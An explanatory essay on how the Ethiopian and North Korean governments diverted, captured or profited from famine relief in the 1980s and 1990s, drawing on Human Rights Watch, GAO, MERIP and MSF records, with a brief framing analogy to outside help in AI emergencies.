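# Government diversion of emergency aid in Ethiopia and North Korea, and what it implies for help in AI emergencies

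## What is aid diversion, and how can a government do it?

Aid diversion is the use of aid for a purpose the donor did not agree to, or by people the donor did not mean to help. Emergency food is vulnerable to diversion because it arrives quickly and in bulk, in places that outsiders barely know, and because the government of the country in need usually handles it. That government may be fighting a war, or maintaining a large army while its people starve. It may want the food for its soldiers, or want to choose which of its people eat.

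The famines in Ethiopia in 1983–85 and North Korea in the 1990s are large-scale examples of the problem. In both, foreign donors who distrusted the government still sent very large amounts of food. A state that asked for outside help against a dangerous AI system might put its helpers in a similar position, because specialists and computing power can also be used for purposes the helpers never agreed to.

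### Two governments and their famines

Ethiopia had been fighting rebels for more than twenty years when the famine came. Africa Watch, the division of Human Rights Watch that covered Africa, dates the war in Eritrea, then the country's northernmost province, from September 1961. In 1974 a revolution overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie and put a group of officers, the Derg, in power. By 1978 Colonel Mengistu Haile Mariam was its undisputed head and had switched Ethiopia's alliance from the United States to the Soviet Union, which re-equipped and greatly enlarged his army. He was fighting the Eritrean People's Liberation Front and, in neighbouring Tigray, the Tigrayan People's Liberation Front.

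The famine was worst in the north, where these wars were going on. Africa Watch estimates that at least 400,000 people died. The government blamed drought, but Africa Watch attributes over half of the deaths to abuses that made the famine earlier, harsher and wider: the army destroyed crops in districts that normally had a surplus, the air force bombed markets, and officials banned the petty trade and seasonal labour that poor families relied on in bad years. After the BBC broadcast a film of the starving in October 1984, large amounts of foreign aid arrived. Most of it went to the Relief and Rehabilitation Commission (RRC), the government's relief agency, and to charities working beside it. In 1985 the government side received about nine-tenths of the aid, but it could reach only a minority of the hungry.

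North Korea had no civil war. Under its planned economy, the government tried to grow all the country's food on mountainous land, only about a fifth of it fit for crops. Farming relied on cheap Soviet energy and fertiliser, so harvests fell when the Soviet Union withdrew its subsidies and then collapsed. In *Hunger and Human Rights*, the political economists Haggard and Noland (2005) trace the famine to the government's failure to adjust to that loss. Most people outside the farms got their grain through the public distribution system, a state network that sold it against ration cards. Rations varied with age and occupation, and a person's occupation depended largely on how loyal the state thought the family was. Officials cut rations in 1987 and launched a campaign in 1991 urging people to eat only two meals a day. Most refugees in later surveys said that the system had collapsed where they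 lived by 1994.

In the spring of 1995 the North Korean government asked Japan and then South Korea for food. In Haggard and Noland's reading, floods that July and August gave it a political basis for a full appeal to the rest of the world. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, started work there that year with three staff. Humanitarian Practice Network's *North Korea* calls the arrangement an "uneasy pact", the country's first with humanitarian agencies in modern times. In *Famine in North Korea*, Haggard and Noland (2007) estimate that the famine killed between 600,000 and one million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population.

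### From the ship to the household

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the United States Congress, reported in *North Korea Restricts Food Aid Monitoring* (1999) that food from the World Food Programme (WFP) generally becomes the property of the recipient government when the ship reaches port or the train crosses the border. In North Korea, WFP still had to answer to its donors for the food after that point. It had a written agreement in which the government promised to deliver the food to certain groups of people and to let WFP staff monitor this. North Korea was not unusual in this respect, since the recipient government distributes the food in most countries where WFP works.

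A government can also delay aid without taking any of it, because it runs the port and decides which ship unloads first. The journalist Paul Vallely saw this happen at Assab, on Ethiopia's Red Sea coast. The authorities had promised to keep three berths free for relief at all times, but they let two Soviet ships carrying 45 tanks, artillery and ammunition unload first. Two ships carrying a total of some 40,000 tonnes of Australian and Canadian grain had to wait at anchor for several days, though their arrival had been scheduled well in advance.

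The state also controlled the transport that carried the sack inland from the port. North Korea was short of fuel, so WFP paid the government $8 for every ton that went by truck, and by August 1999 it had paid more than $5 million. State officials filled in the waybills that WFP used to try to track the cargo. In a war, a government can use its control of roads and trucks to stop nearly all relief. During an offensive in August 1985, the Ethiopian army commandeered all transport in Eritrea, and the RRC's deliveries there almost ceased.

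The grain next went to a county warehouse. According to Haggard and Noland, a committee of middle-ranking government and party officials ran each warehouse. Central authorities might press the committee to send grain to another region, a local garrison or factory might want a share, and some officials wanted to sell it. Grain for schools, orphanages and hospitals passed through the same warehouses as everyone else's, then went out to more than 40,000 institutions. Outside checks were weakest between the warehouses and the institutions, and Haggard and Noland judged diversion most likely there.

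Whoever draws up the list of recipients can also divert food without handling it. Officials can register people who do not exist and keep the food meant for them. U4's *Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, a review from an anti-corruption research centre, describes such "ghost beneficiaries", as well as camp managers who registered members of dominant clans and excluded minorities. Donors have come to see the list as a risk. USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025) records that USAID, the American aid agency, stopped food aid to Ethiopia in 2023 after finding donated food on sale in local markets, and that one of the reforms it sought was to keep the Ethiopian government from influencing who received food.

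All these steps depend on the government's power to admit foreigners or keep them out. North Korea routinely refused visas to private charities that had not first committed to an amount of aid, so they had to promise aid before they could assess the need. It also tied the number of foreign staff to the dollar value of the aid, and asked staff to leave if donations dropped. An agency that protested by sending less food would therefore also lose some of the staff who monitored where the food went.

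### Four ways to benefit

A government can gain from all this in four ways, and only one of them involves a missing sack.

A government can take the goods. According to an article that MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East, reprinted from *African Business*, U.S. congressional auditors found in 1984 that Somalia's armed forces had received 9 percent of 16,000 tons of American emergency food, and other government bodies 21 percent. The hungry people it was meant for received 12 percent. The remaining 58 percent never left storage, which is a failure of relief but not obviously a diversion.

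A government can decide who is fed, and where. According to Human Rights Watch's *War and the Use of Relief as a Weapon in Eritrea, 1984-88*, whole families in government-held parts of rural Eritrea had to come in to register for food. They then received rations too small and frequent to carry home, which kept them in guarded villages where the army could control them. The food did reach hungry people, so a monitor counting rations would have found nothing wrong. This is better called *capture*, which means that the recipient government controls an aid operation so that it serves the government's aims, even when the goods reach the right people. A review on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, points to government-held Syria as a well-documented recent example.

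A government can earn money from the relief operation. Ethiopia's government made relief agencies sell it their dollars at 2.07 birr each when the market rate was two to three times higher, so an agency that brought in $1,000 got 2,070 birr instead of between 4,000 and 6,000. It also charged port fees, import duties and licence fees. Human Rights Watch says that this became the government's major source of foreign exchange. Cultural Survival, an indigenous-rights organisation, makes much the same claim for the period from October 1984 and adds that hard currency is used to buy weapons.

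Lastly, a government can benefit without interfering with the aid or the agencies, because aid frees its own resources for other uses. This is called *fungibility*. If a government plans to buy 300,000 tons of grain abroad and then receives the same amount as a gift, it can cancel the purchase. Even if all the donated grain reaches hungry people, the country has no more food than it would have had, and the government keeps the money. Haggard and Noland argue that North Korea did something close to this. Its commercial grain imports fell as aid arrived. In 1999, while cutting those imports to less than 200,000 tons, it bought 40 MiG-21 fighters and eight military helicopters from Kazakhstan.

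An inspector at a warehouse could not detect that. The evidence has to come from trade figures and from an estimate of what the government would have bought without aid, which is difficult to make. Haggard and Noland held commercial imports at their 1993 level, added the actual harvests and left out aid. They found that the country would have had more than its minimum need in every year up to 2003. But their calculation assumes that North Korea could have gone on paying for the imports. GAO lists an inability to afford commercial food imports among the widely accepted causes of the shortage, and to the extent that this is right, aid filled a gap the government could not have filled itself. The fighters show that the government had some foreign currency to spend, but it is harder to tell how much more grain it could have bought over the whole decade.

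### State policy and private theft

The word "diversion" also covers ordinary stealing, and writers on aid disagree about what counts as diversion. According to the USAID Office of Inspector General, the agency's guidance treats diversion as a type of fraud when someone uses food or funds for personal gain. U4 cites one group of researchers who use "corruption" when aid workers enrich themselves and "diversion" when armed groups or other outsiders take a share. It also cites two researchers who count aid as diverted whenever it fails to reach the people the donor intended, even if the cause is the weather.

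For Ethiopia and North Korea, it is useful to ask who gains from the diversion. A storekeeper who sells ten sacks of aid for his own profit undermines his government's plan, while a ministry that sends them to a barracks is carrying the plan out. Theft and government diversion call for different safeguards, and a country can be nearly free of theft while its government uses relief for political ends. MERIP reports that in September 1985 Frank Carlin, who ran Catholic Relief Services in Ethiopia, said he had never seen an emergency effort so free of corruption in twenty years of relief work. At the time, the United States and many independent observers were accusing the Ethiopian government of denying food to people in rebel areas.

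When WFP officials defended their North Korean programme, they told GAO that respect for authority and strict regimentation made theft unlikely, and called this a natural safeguard. It may well have protected against petty theft, but it would not protect against diversion ordered by the government, because regimented people carry out orders. The officials had stronger reasons to doubt that the army took the food, including that soldiers had first claim on the national harvest.

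The same sack of food can go through both kinds of diversion. After rebels captured the Eritrean garrison town of Afabet in 1988, a Canadian journalist found flour marked as a gift of Canada in the government army's stores and in every shop he visited. He was told that individual soldiers had secretly sold it to the shopkeepers for profit. For North Korea, Haggard and Noland suspect that most diversion came from county officials with mixed motives rather than from a central conspiracy. Foreign witnesses and refugees described army units taking food, but outsiders could not tell whether the commanders were acting on orders.

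### Counting what was diverted

Governments that divert aid do not publish the figures, so outsiders have to infer them. One of the clearest attempts was in Chad in 1985, during a famine and civil war. Officials of several private relief agencies suspected that the army was eating food meant for civilians, even though President Hissène Habré's Western backers were already sending the army its own food. In May and June, the officials compared the tonnage sent to each place, as listed in WFP's transport records, with the number of needy people living there. A large delivery to a place with few or no needy people suggested diversion.

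Of 9,458 tons in the period they studied, at least 1,570, or about 16 percent, went to other purposes. About half of that went to places that had a military base and no civilian population. The rest was handed out along Habré's route as he toured the country to build support. MERIP's account does not identify who ate this food, and some of them may have been hungry. It still counts as diversion because the president's travels, not need, determined where the food went.

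A major advantage of this method is that it requires only delivery records and a population estimate, not access to barracks or warehouses. But it can't detect diversion where soldiers and hungry civilians live side by side, because a delivery there looks right on paper whoever eats the food. The researchers suspected that the army took food in such places too, and they described their total as only the most obvious diversions, so it is better read as a minimum. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure because the researchers withheld their names for fear of official retaliation. The researchers also had to trust that each truck went to the destination listed in its papers.

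Even a sound estimate of the percentage of aid diverted depends heavily on the area it covers. The United Nations estimated in late 1985 that about 5 percent of relief across Ethiopia was not reaching the people it was meant for, which aid officials considered low. According to Human Rights Watch, the UN's own food monitor had estimated that about a third of the relief in Eritrea, where the war was, was going to government militias.

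## How did Ethiopia's government use famine relief in its war?

The militiamen who took so much of Eritrea's relief belonged to an army of 210,000 regular soldiers and 170,000 militia. The army spent eleven of the thirteen months after October 1984 on major offensives, while large amounts of foreign food were arriving. The government used that food to pay militiamen and to hold rural people in places the army could guard. It also used relief convoys to protect its roads and kept food out of rebel-held areas. Most of the evidence comes from *Evil Days* (1991), an Africa Watch book from Human Rights Watch. It draws mainly on accounts from refugees, relief workers and journalists, so some details rest on a single witness.

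### Wheat for the militia

The government trained and armed peasant militias and sent them to fight without wages, giving them relief grain instead. They became known in Eritrea as *milisha sirnai*, the "wheat militia".

The government began diverting food to its forces before the BBC's film brought in large amounts of aid. Dawit Wolde Giorgis, who headed the government's relief agency, the RRC, later wrote that Mengistu "requested" in June 1984 that the RRC divert food to the army. Dawit proposed feeding the peasant militias instead, reasoning that regular soldiers were on the government payroll while militiamen had nothing, and that "feeding them was like feeding peasants". Yishak Tsegai, the deputy administrator of Eritrea, told a reporter that militiamen had priority because they had no fixed salary. He put their number at 20,000, though Human Rights Watch thinks it was closer to 50,000.

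In Eritrea and Tigray, a Drought Emergency Committee, rather than the RRC, had the final say over who received relief. Only one of the committee's members came from the RRC, and the committee in Eritrea reportedly gave food to the militias against that member's wishes.

In June 1985, a UN food monitor in Eritrea documented that each militiaman regularly received 90 kg of wheat a month. Officials hid this by entering six names for him on the ration list. A civilian got 10 to 20 kg, so six names at about 15 kg each would produce the 90. The militiaman ate roughly half and sold the rest. His family often drew normal rations as well. When food ran short, the militia received theirs first and civilians got nothing.

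The fraud would have been hard to detect from the paperwork, because the six rations leaving the store would have matched six names on the list of recipients. An inspector would have had to look for the other five people to discover it.

Kurt Jansson, the UN's emergency coordinator in Addis Ababa, chose not to publicise the monitor's report and denied press stories about diversion. He later admitted that it had happened but said that it "could not be considered wrong", because the same men would have received relief had they stayed on their farms. This argument has some merit, since a conscripted peasant in a famine zone is hungry too, and the rebels fed their own militiamen on similar grounds. But it justifies only a civilian ration of 10 to 20 kg, not the other 70 or 80 kg. It also leaves out the benefit to the government, which got armed men it did not have to pay. Those men had a strong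 reason to stay in the militia while their neighbours' rations were less certain than theirs.

In Tigray the government fed about 15,000 militiamen. After the Tigrayan People's Liberation Front (TPLF) captured the provincial capital, Meqele, a visitor went through the looted RRC offices in March 1989 and found file after file listing militia units that received assistance. Residents told her that the RRC had fed only the militias and their families. The files are better evidence than the residents' accounts, because the residents were talking to someone who had come from the rebel side, in a town the rebels had just taken.

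Regular soldiers had less need of relief food, at least at first. The CIA's secret assessment *Ethiopia* (1985) reported that the government made sure soldiers and their families had basic foodstuffs, including some that had disappeared from shops in the capital. The army had suffered only brief, local shortages. The analysts expected the government to divert relief shipments without hesitation if serious shortages developed, but in June 1985 they still treated large-scale diversion to the regular army as a prediction. The donated flour in the garrison stores at Afabet shows that relief was reaching the army by 1988. A year later, soldiers and militiamen in Eritrea were selling so much relief food that traders carried it across the battle lines into Tigray, where it helped keep food prices low and fed hungry people who could afford to buy it.

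### Food inside guarded villages

Guerrillas depend on villagers for food, shelter and information, so one way to fight them is to remove the villagers. Human Rights Watch's *Counter-Insurgency and Famine in Tigray and Its Borderlands, 1980-84* describes the government's approach in Tigray as "draining the sea to catch the fish". The army there relied on offensives, bombing and tight controls on movement, and offered people no relief. Once aid arrived in large quantities, the army in Eritrea could attract people with food as well as drive them out by force.

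Rural families in Eritrea often had to pay 5 birr to register for rations, which were small and frequent and so tied them to the place of distribution. Most of these places were what the government called protected villages. Each was ringed with anti-personnel mines and had only one or two permitted entrances, and soldiers enforced a curfew and restricted movement. The mines and curfew confined residents, even if they also kept guerrillas out.

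The system would not have held people who could get food elsewhere. The Eritrean Relief Association (ERA), linked to the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF), ran its own distribution centres with food from Sudan, and the army threatened people who used them. In March 1986, a villager named Said Ali Mohamed told an interviewer at one of these centres that soldiers surrounded his village and would kill his family if they found the food. He planned to hide it in the hills and fetch a little at a time.

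Human Rights Watch and MERIP differ on how firmly the government held people in Eritrea. According to MERIP, farmers there could enter government territory, collect food from centres run by Catholic Relief Services, and go home to villages under the EPLF. MERIP says that in Tigray, by contrast, officials kept people in enormous feeding centres and later moved them south. The two accounts of Eritrea may both be true, since Human Rights Watch describes the countryside outside the towns, mostly in 1986 and 1987, while MERIP describes a few sites that opened in 1985 under an American-funded programme called Food for the North.

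There is less doubt that military considerations influenced where the food was. All six of that programme's centres were in government garrisons. One was in Barentu, a road junction in one of the most thinly populated parts of Eritrea. Catholic Relief Services withdrew with the army when the EPLF captured the town in July 1985. According to MERIP, the charity resumed feeding within hours of the army retaking it.

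Catholic Relief Services and USAID told their critics that the need for food outweighed any military effect. They added that the EPLF was happy for anyone to feed Eritreans, and that a few months of rations would not win people over after 25 years of war. The last point was probably right. The EPLF grew from 12,000 fighters in 1984 to about 30,000 in 1987, and almost 250,000 Eritreans went to Sudan instead of the government's centres. Many peasants who fled there said they would rather walk for three to six weeks than risk going to a distribution centre run by the army. But a guarded village can serve its military purpose without winning anybody's loyalty, as long as it keeps the guerrillas away from the people inside.

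### Trucks, convoys and roads

The army's seizure of transport in August 1985 did more immediate damage to relief than any documented theft of grain. RRC distributions in Eritrea and Tigray fell 85 percent, from 14,122 tonnes in July to 2,069 tonnes in August. The army may have wanted the trucks only for its offensive, with no intention of starving anyone, but the effect on people waiting for food was the same.

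The government made similar choices with aircraft. The CIA reported that during a fuel shortage, military planes received fuel while relief planes stayed on the ground. During the emergency airlift to Meqele in October 1984, the head of the RRC, the government's own relief agency, could not at first get transport planes from the armed forces. The planes came only after the Italian ambassador raised the problem with Mengistu.

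The August offensive also hit relief to rebel-held areas, because one of its aims was to cut ERA's supply routes from Sudan. The army closed the main route, through the Sudanese border town of Kassala, on 25 August. ERA estimated that it lost 20,000 tonnes of food aid to the army during the campaign. ERA had an interest in a high figure, but if the figure is roughly right, the army captured the equivalent of a quarter of the about 80,000 tonnes that went to rebel-held Eritrea and Tigray in the year to October 1985.

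On roads where the EPLF was active, the army often sent a relief convoy or a civilian bus ahead of its own vehicles. If the first vehicles got through safely, the military ones followed, so relief drivers and bus passengers were in effect testing the road for mines and ambushes. Some convoys mixed relief trucks with military ones, and it was often unclear which was which. In July 1988 a bus travelling between Asmara, the Eritrean capital, and Tigray struck a mine and caught fire. The government said 34 passengers died.

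This meant that almost anything the rebels did helped the government. They could either let mixed convoys through, military supplies included, or attack and burn food. On 23 October 1987 EPLF fighters stopped 34 trucks south of Asmara and set them alight with their own fuel, killing one driver. Twenty-three of the trucks carried relief food, much of it from Band Aid, the charity founded by the musician Bob Geldof. The EPLF said three trucks were carrying arms, but nobody has substantiated this. Only small door stickers, unreadable from a distance, identified the relief trucks.

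The government rejected a safe-passage agreement within days of the attack. Band Aid, the EPLF and a consortium of relief agencies then worked out a more modest scheme to mark the relief trucks in each convoy with large flags and tell the EPLF in advance when they were coming. This might have removed some of the danger, but Michael Priestley, who by then ran the UN emergency office in Ethiopia, turned it down. The agencies and the EPLF relied on informal messages instead. In the following months the EPLF did not attack any convoy of marked relief trucks that travelled without military vehicles. In January 1988 it burned another mixed convoy, and there is no sign that its fighters tried to spare the relief trucks, although the EPLF had promised they would.

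### Keeping food from rebel areas

In December 1984 diplomats and relief workers in Addis Ababa estimated that the government could reach only 22 percent of the people affected by the famine. The Eritrean Relief Association (ERA) and its Tigrayan counterpart, the Relief Society of Tigray (REST), could reach most of the others from Sudan, driving at night to avoid air attack. The government maintained that its Relief and Rehabilitation Commission (RRC) could reach the whole country. When an American diplomat proposed a truce to let food through, the acting foreign minister replied that this meant making "an arrangement with criminals".

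The government also obstructed relief deliveries it had not approved. The CIA reported that the government refused to authorise relief for rebel-held areas and denied travel permits to foreign aid officials. According to MERIP, government aircraft regularly bombed truck convoys from Sudan and hit nine of REST's feeding centres in early 1985. In January 1985 the authorities seized the relief ship *Golden Venture*, which was carrying Australian wheat for ERA and REST and a drilling rig for wells in Tigray. This was the third such seizure in less than six months.

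A 1985 US memorandum, since published by the State Department, records that Mengistu saw American concern for the hungry in Tigray and Eritrea as a pretext for helping the rebels. Relief did pose a military problem for him, because food that lets villagers stay in a rebel area also lets them go on supporting the rebels, and some of it will reach fighters. Food distributed by his own side could help the government's war effort in the same way, and he was content to let it do so.

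Withholding relief probably killed fewer people than stopping ordinary trade did. Human Rights Watch estimates that relief was at most the last tenth of what kept rural people alive. The rest came from their own crops and animals, wild foods, paid work and the market. The army's controls on traders and migrants, and the bombing of markets, kept grain from moving from districts with a surplus to those without. Prices in late 1984 are consistent with this. 100 kg of grain cost about 300 birr in eastern Tigray and 70 in northern Gonder, a province to the south-west. Traders would normally respond to a gap that large by carrying grain to Tigray until the gap narrowed.

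Failed harvests also raise prices, so prices alone can't show how much of the scarcity the army caused. Cutler's doctoral thesis, *The Development of the 1983-85 Famine in Northern Ethiopia* (1988), gives crop failure more weight. It drew on interviews with 100 famine refugees in Sudan and on crop and price records, and found that the crop failures were severe and prolonged. Cutler agrees that the state put warfare and collective farming ahead of famine relief. The disagreement is over how much hunger there would have been without the war, and it doesn't change the finding that the government tried to keep relief out of rebel areas.

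### The exchange rate

The government also made money from relief. Agencies needed birr to hire drivers or rent warehouses, and they had to buy it at the government's unfavourable official exchange rate.

Suppose an agency had to spend $1 million inside Ethiopia. At the official rate of 2.07 birr to the dollar, it would have received 2.07 million birr. The market rate was two to three times the official one, so the same dollars would have bought between 4.14 million and 6.21 million birr on the market. The birr the agency actually received were worth only about $333,000 to $500,000 at market rates. The government therefore kept between half and two-thirds of the agency's money before the agency had bought anything.

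Human Rights Watch calls this a tax of 100 to 150 percent. Its own range of market rates implies 100 to 200 percent, since an agency paid three dollars for one dollar's worth of birr when the market rate was three times the official rate. Even the lower figure may be somewhat too high, because if agencies had been free to sell millions of dollars on the open market, the extra supply would have lowered the dollar's price.

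The exchange rate did not affect food shipped in kind, because nobody had to change it into birr. Human Rights Watch writes that "all foreign assistance" was exchanged at the official rate, but this cannot be literally true, since the relief operation delivered 975,000 tonnes of food to the government side in a year. The 2.07 rate applied only to cash that agencies spent locally, although port charges and import duties could add to the cost of bringing in goods. It would therefore be wrong to count half of the $784 million in total aid to Ethiopia in 1985 as profit for the government.

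The claim that relief became the government's main source of foreign exchange is also hard to assess without a figure for local spending. The CIA estimated Ethiopia's export earnings in 1984 at about $400 million, with more than three-fifths from coffee. For relief to overtake coffee, agencies would have had to bring in more than $240 million a year in cash, which seems a lot to spend on trucking, wages and rent. But even a few million dollars would have helped the government, because its reserves had fallen to $41 million by the end of 1984, enough for two and a half weeks of imports.

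Foreign aid may also have freed up money in the government's own budget. Country Studies' *The Politics of Drought and Famine*, from the US Library of Congress, concludes that famine relief allowed the regime to spend more on suppressing the rebellions. Defence already took almost $400 million a year, nearly half of current spending. But aid can only free up money that a government would otherwise have spent on relief, and this government had shown little inclination to spend much on starving peasants. The CIA noted that the government openly relied on Western donors to feed the countryside. The saving is more plausible for the militias, because their loyalty mattered to the government and it would otherwise have had to feed or pay them itself.

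### How much food was diverted?

Donors had worried about diversion before the aid arrived. The GAO found that the United States had been cautious about sending large amounts of food to a Marxist government when it could not verify the need in detail and the food might be diverted. In March 1983 the *Sunday Times* of London reported that the Ethiopian government was selling babies' food to buy Soviet arms. Several delegations from donor countries investigated over the next year or so and found only occasional "loans" of food to the army.

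The later estimates look contradictory until one compares what each of them counted.

| Source of estimate | Area | Share diverted | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, late 1985 | All Ethiopia | About 5% | Relief that did not reach the intended people |
| US General Accounting Office, 1985 | All Ethiopia | 4.3% | Diversion, but not food for militias |
| UN food monitor, June 1985 | Eritrea | About one third | Food going to militias |
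| Human Rights Watch, 1991 | All Ethiopia | Quite possibly no more than 5–10% | Food going to the army and militias |

Stars and Stripes (March 1986), the American military's newspaper, reported that Western aid workers, UN officials and diplomats in Ethiopia generally praised the country's record in distributing food. A spokesman for Catholic Relief Services said his staff had never known large amounts of it to disappear, and his logistics officer believed that more went missing on the docks of New York and Houston. They may well have been right that large amounts of food did not go missing, but grain that a militiaman collected under six names would not have counted as missing, because the records showed that somebody had received it.

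The militia figures allow a rough check on the national total. If 20,000 militiamen in Eritrea and 15,000 in Tigray each received 90 kg a month, they took 37,800 tonnes a year, or 3.9 percent of the 975,000 tonnes that reached the government side. With 50,000 in Eritrea, the total rises to 70,200 tonnes, or 7.2 percent. Both estimates assume that militiamen in Tigray received as much as those in Eritrea and that nobody missed a month, neither of which is certain. Still, they suggest that the monitor's figure of one third and a national figure of 5 to 10 percent can both be right, because the militias were concentrated in the war zone while the relief operation covered much of the country.

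On the same assumptions, the relief food that went to militias, which the General Accounting Office did not count, was about as much as all the diversion it did count, or more. Adding the two gives a national diversion rate of roughly 8 to 12 percent, two or three times the office's figure.

Even a five percent loss was important, because it came to 48,750 tonnes of food. Shared among all 380,000 soldiers and militiamen, that is about 128 kg each a year, or 350 grams a day. Human Rights Watch says this would have been enough to feed the entire armed forces. That slightly overstates it, since 128 kg a year is close to the bottom of the range that civilians in Eritrea received. But the food would have provided a basic grain ration for every man in one of Africa's largest armies, while aid officials could still fairly describe the operation's losses as low.

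These percentages leave out the other military uses of relief, such as the rations in the guarded villages. They also leave out food stuck in port because the army had taken the trucks, since that food was delayed rather than diverted. Even if donors had ended all diversion, their aid could still have helped the army control the countryside.

### Allegations against the rebels

The rebel fronts benefited from relief too. Local councils in their areas distributed food from ERA and REST to the poor, and militiamen, who were otherwise poor farmers, received a share. Other recipients gave some of their food to fighters, under social pressure if not direct coercion. In Human Rights Watch's view, the fronts benefited most because relief let people stay in their villages instead of leaving for Sudan.

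A more serious charge is that the fronts took relief directly for their armies. The Ethiopian government, defectors and Jansson all made this charge, but nobody had confirmed it when Human Rights Watch published its account in 1991. The lack of confirmation is only limited reassurance, because donors never asked for an independent account of everything they had given, although foreign monitors often followed particular consignments, more intensively than on the government side. Even a small diversion would also have mattered here, since five percent of the food sent across the border, about 4,000 tonnes, would have fed around half of the two fronts' fighters.

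In a 1985 paper that the BBC quoted 25 years later, the CIA also judged that the rebels were "almost certainly" diverting some of the funds they raised for relief to military purposes. The quoted judgment does not indicate how much they diverted.

In March 2010 the BBC World Service programme *Assignment* made a much larger claim, based on the accounts of two former TPLF members. According to UPI's *Ethiopia famine aid spent on weapons*, Gebremedhin Araya said he had dressed as a Muslim merchant to sell grain to an aid agency, with sacks of sand hidden beneath the sacks of grain, and had handed the money to the TPLF's leaders. Aregawi Berhe, a former commander, said that $100 million in aid had gone through the TPLF in 1985 and that 95 percent of it was spent on weapons or on a political party within the movement.

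The second claim is hard to reconcile with other figures. MERIP estimated that ERA and REST together received a total of about $70 million in outside support in 1985, their best year. The TPLF could hardly have diverted $95 million from that, even if REST had received every dollar and bought no food. Aregawi may have been including other years or funds, but then the 95 percent figure needs a different explanation.

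The Band Aid Trust complained to the BBC, whose Editorial Complaints Unit found no evidence that the rebels had diverted Band Aid or Live Aid money to buy weapons (*Analysis of complaints*, 2010). *Assignment* had unintentionally given that impression, and several news items had said it outright. The unit also found that the programme had not made clear how far Aregawi's evidence, including the 95 percent figure, was open to question. The BBC broadcast apologies on television and radio that November. According to The Independent's *BBC apologises over Live Aid money reports*, it admitted that the claim about Band Aid was "misleading and unfair". Brian Barder, Britain's ambassador in Addis Ababa during the famine, thought the apology did not go far enough.

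The BBC did not withdraw the wider allegation that the TPLF had diverted aid. The complaints unit ruled that *Assignment* had not relied too heavily on Gebremedhin, whose story concerned money from a different charity, Christian Aid. He described a fraud in which he said he had taken part, so his account is more useful than a second-hand estimate, though it still depends largely on his word. If it is true, the TPLF cheated at least one agency out of cash meant for food, but it does not establish what share of REST's aid was diverted.

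## How did famine relief serve forced resettlement in Ethiopia?

In Tigray and the neighbouring province of Wollo, the government used food to help move people to sites hundreds of miles away in the south and west, whereas in Eritrea the army used it to keep people in places it could guard. The government aimed to resettle 1.5 million people. *Resettlement*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's *Evil Days*, reports that it moved about 600,000 in three phases: November 1984 to May 1985, October 1985 to January 1986, and November 1987 to March 1988. Cultural Survival's *Famine Returns to Ethiopia* (1988) gives a figure of some 800,000.

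The government presented resettlement as famine relief. Drought and erosion had ruined the northern highlands, it argued, while fertile land elsewhere lay unused. Up to a million people had already moved south between 1950 and 1974, mostly by choice, and the World Bank agreed that the highlands were overpopulated. After the revolution the state took over resettlement and managed it badly. It moved 187,000 people in ten years, and in 1984 some 70,000 settlers still needed food aid. The Relief and Rehabilitation Commission (RRC) stopped the work in 1983 to find out what had gone wrong. It finished its review in September 1984 and recommended resettling people slowly and on a small scale. Two months later the government began resettling them quickly and on a large scale.

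The Tigrayan rebels and many outside observers suspected a military motive. A guard told one Tigrayan settler that his whole district supported the rebels and that the government would break anyone who lived there. Settlers also gave the government a foothold in the south-west, where another rebel movement was gaining ground. But the settlers' origins fit neither the official purpose nor the military one well. In 1984–85, 56 percent of those taken from Wollo came from two districts that were easy to reach and had suffered only a short drought. Another 13 percent came from Wag and Lasta, which were remote and where hunger was much worse. Every district in the north had a quota, and officials seem to have filled the quotas wherever people were easiest to get hold of.

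### From the feeding centre to the truck

The fullest record comes from Korem, a relief camp in northern Wollo where the French medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) began work in April 1984. *Famine and Forced Relocations in Ethiopia 1984-1986* (Binet, 2025) compiles MSF's field reports and letters, press coverage from the time, and later interviews with MSF staff.

Food drew people to places where the government could seize them for resettlement. Some had walked 160 km to Korem for grain. Refugees from Wollo later said that officials had told their peasant associations to send strong young men with pack animals to collect a ration. Soldiers then took the men and left the animals behind.

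Once people were in the camp, officials made it hard to stay. In late 1984 the local party leader told MSF not to put up its tents, saying that if camps were too comfortable, people would neither go home nor go south. In February 1985 the authorities forbade MSF to hand out blankets, clothing or tents, although the nights were freezing. A relief official told the *Washington Post* that nearly 20,000 blankets were in storage at Korem at about that time. In mid-March the RRC's local representative cut off food to everyone under 45 for several weeks. Paul Vallely reported that camps for people awaiting transfer served two cooked meals a day, half a mile from relief camps where the government was withholding grain.

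When these pressures produced too few volunteers, soldiers took people by force. MSF staff found the Korem camp half empty one morning in December 1984 and again in early March, when soldiers had also searched the hospital wards. The best-recorded raid came in October 1985. The camp held about 25,000 people on the 24th, by MSF's count, and 6,000 the next morning. Militiamen had forced about 600 people onto trucks, and almost all the others who left had fled to the hills. Two or three of the trucks belonged to the British charity Save the Children, and officials briefly detained two of its employees for refusing to drive them.

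By the following Tuesday MSF counted 19,092 people, so about 6,000 were still missing, including 42 children and 64 adults who had been hospital patients. If the militia took only 600, roughly nine in ten of the missing had fled food and treatment out of fear. Human Rights Watch considers this fear a major reason people in Tigray did not come forward for relief.

At Kelala, also in Wollo, officials refused for months to let MSF open a centre where it could feed the weakest children under supervision, saying that a centre would attract a crowd. By October 1985 MSF had registered 6,127 children there who weighed less than 70 percent of normal for their height. The authorities let it distribute dry food, but families shared or sold this, and thieves took some of it. The RRC later claimed that MSF had never asked to open a centre, but Binet reproduces a telex of 7 October in which MSF proposed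 starting with only 100 children. An MSF doctor wrote that more than 3,000 of the 9,500 children MSF registered over five months died.

The refusal alone does not prove a plan to drive people out, because crowded camps were dangerous. Cholera had killed 1,500 people at Korem in a few weeks that spring, and the Belgian branch of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) told its donors that it hoped to avoid large gatherings. But according to MSF, the RRC ran feeding centres in neighbouring areas that admitted children only if their parents agreed to move. MSF's *Chronology of Events 1973-1986* also records that in November its team at Kelala found 800 people whom the authorities had held in an open field for a week, waiting for trucks, which fear of crowds cannot explain.

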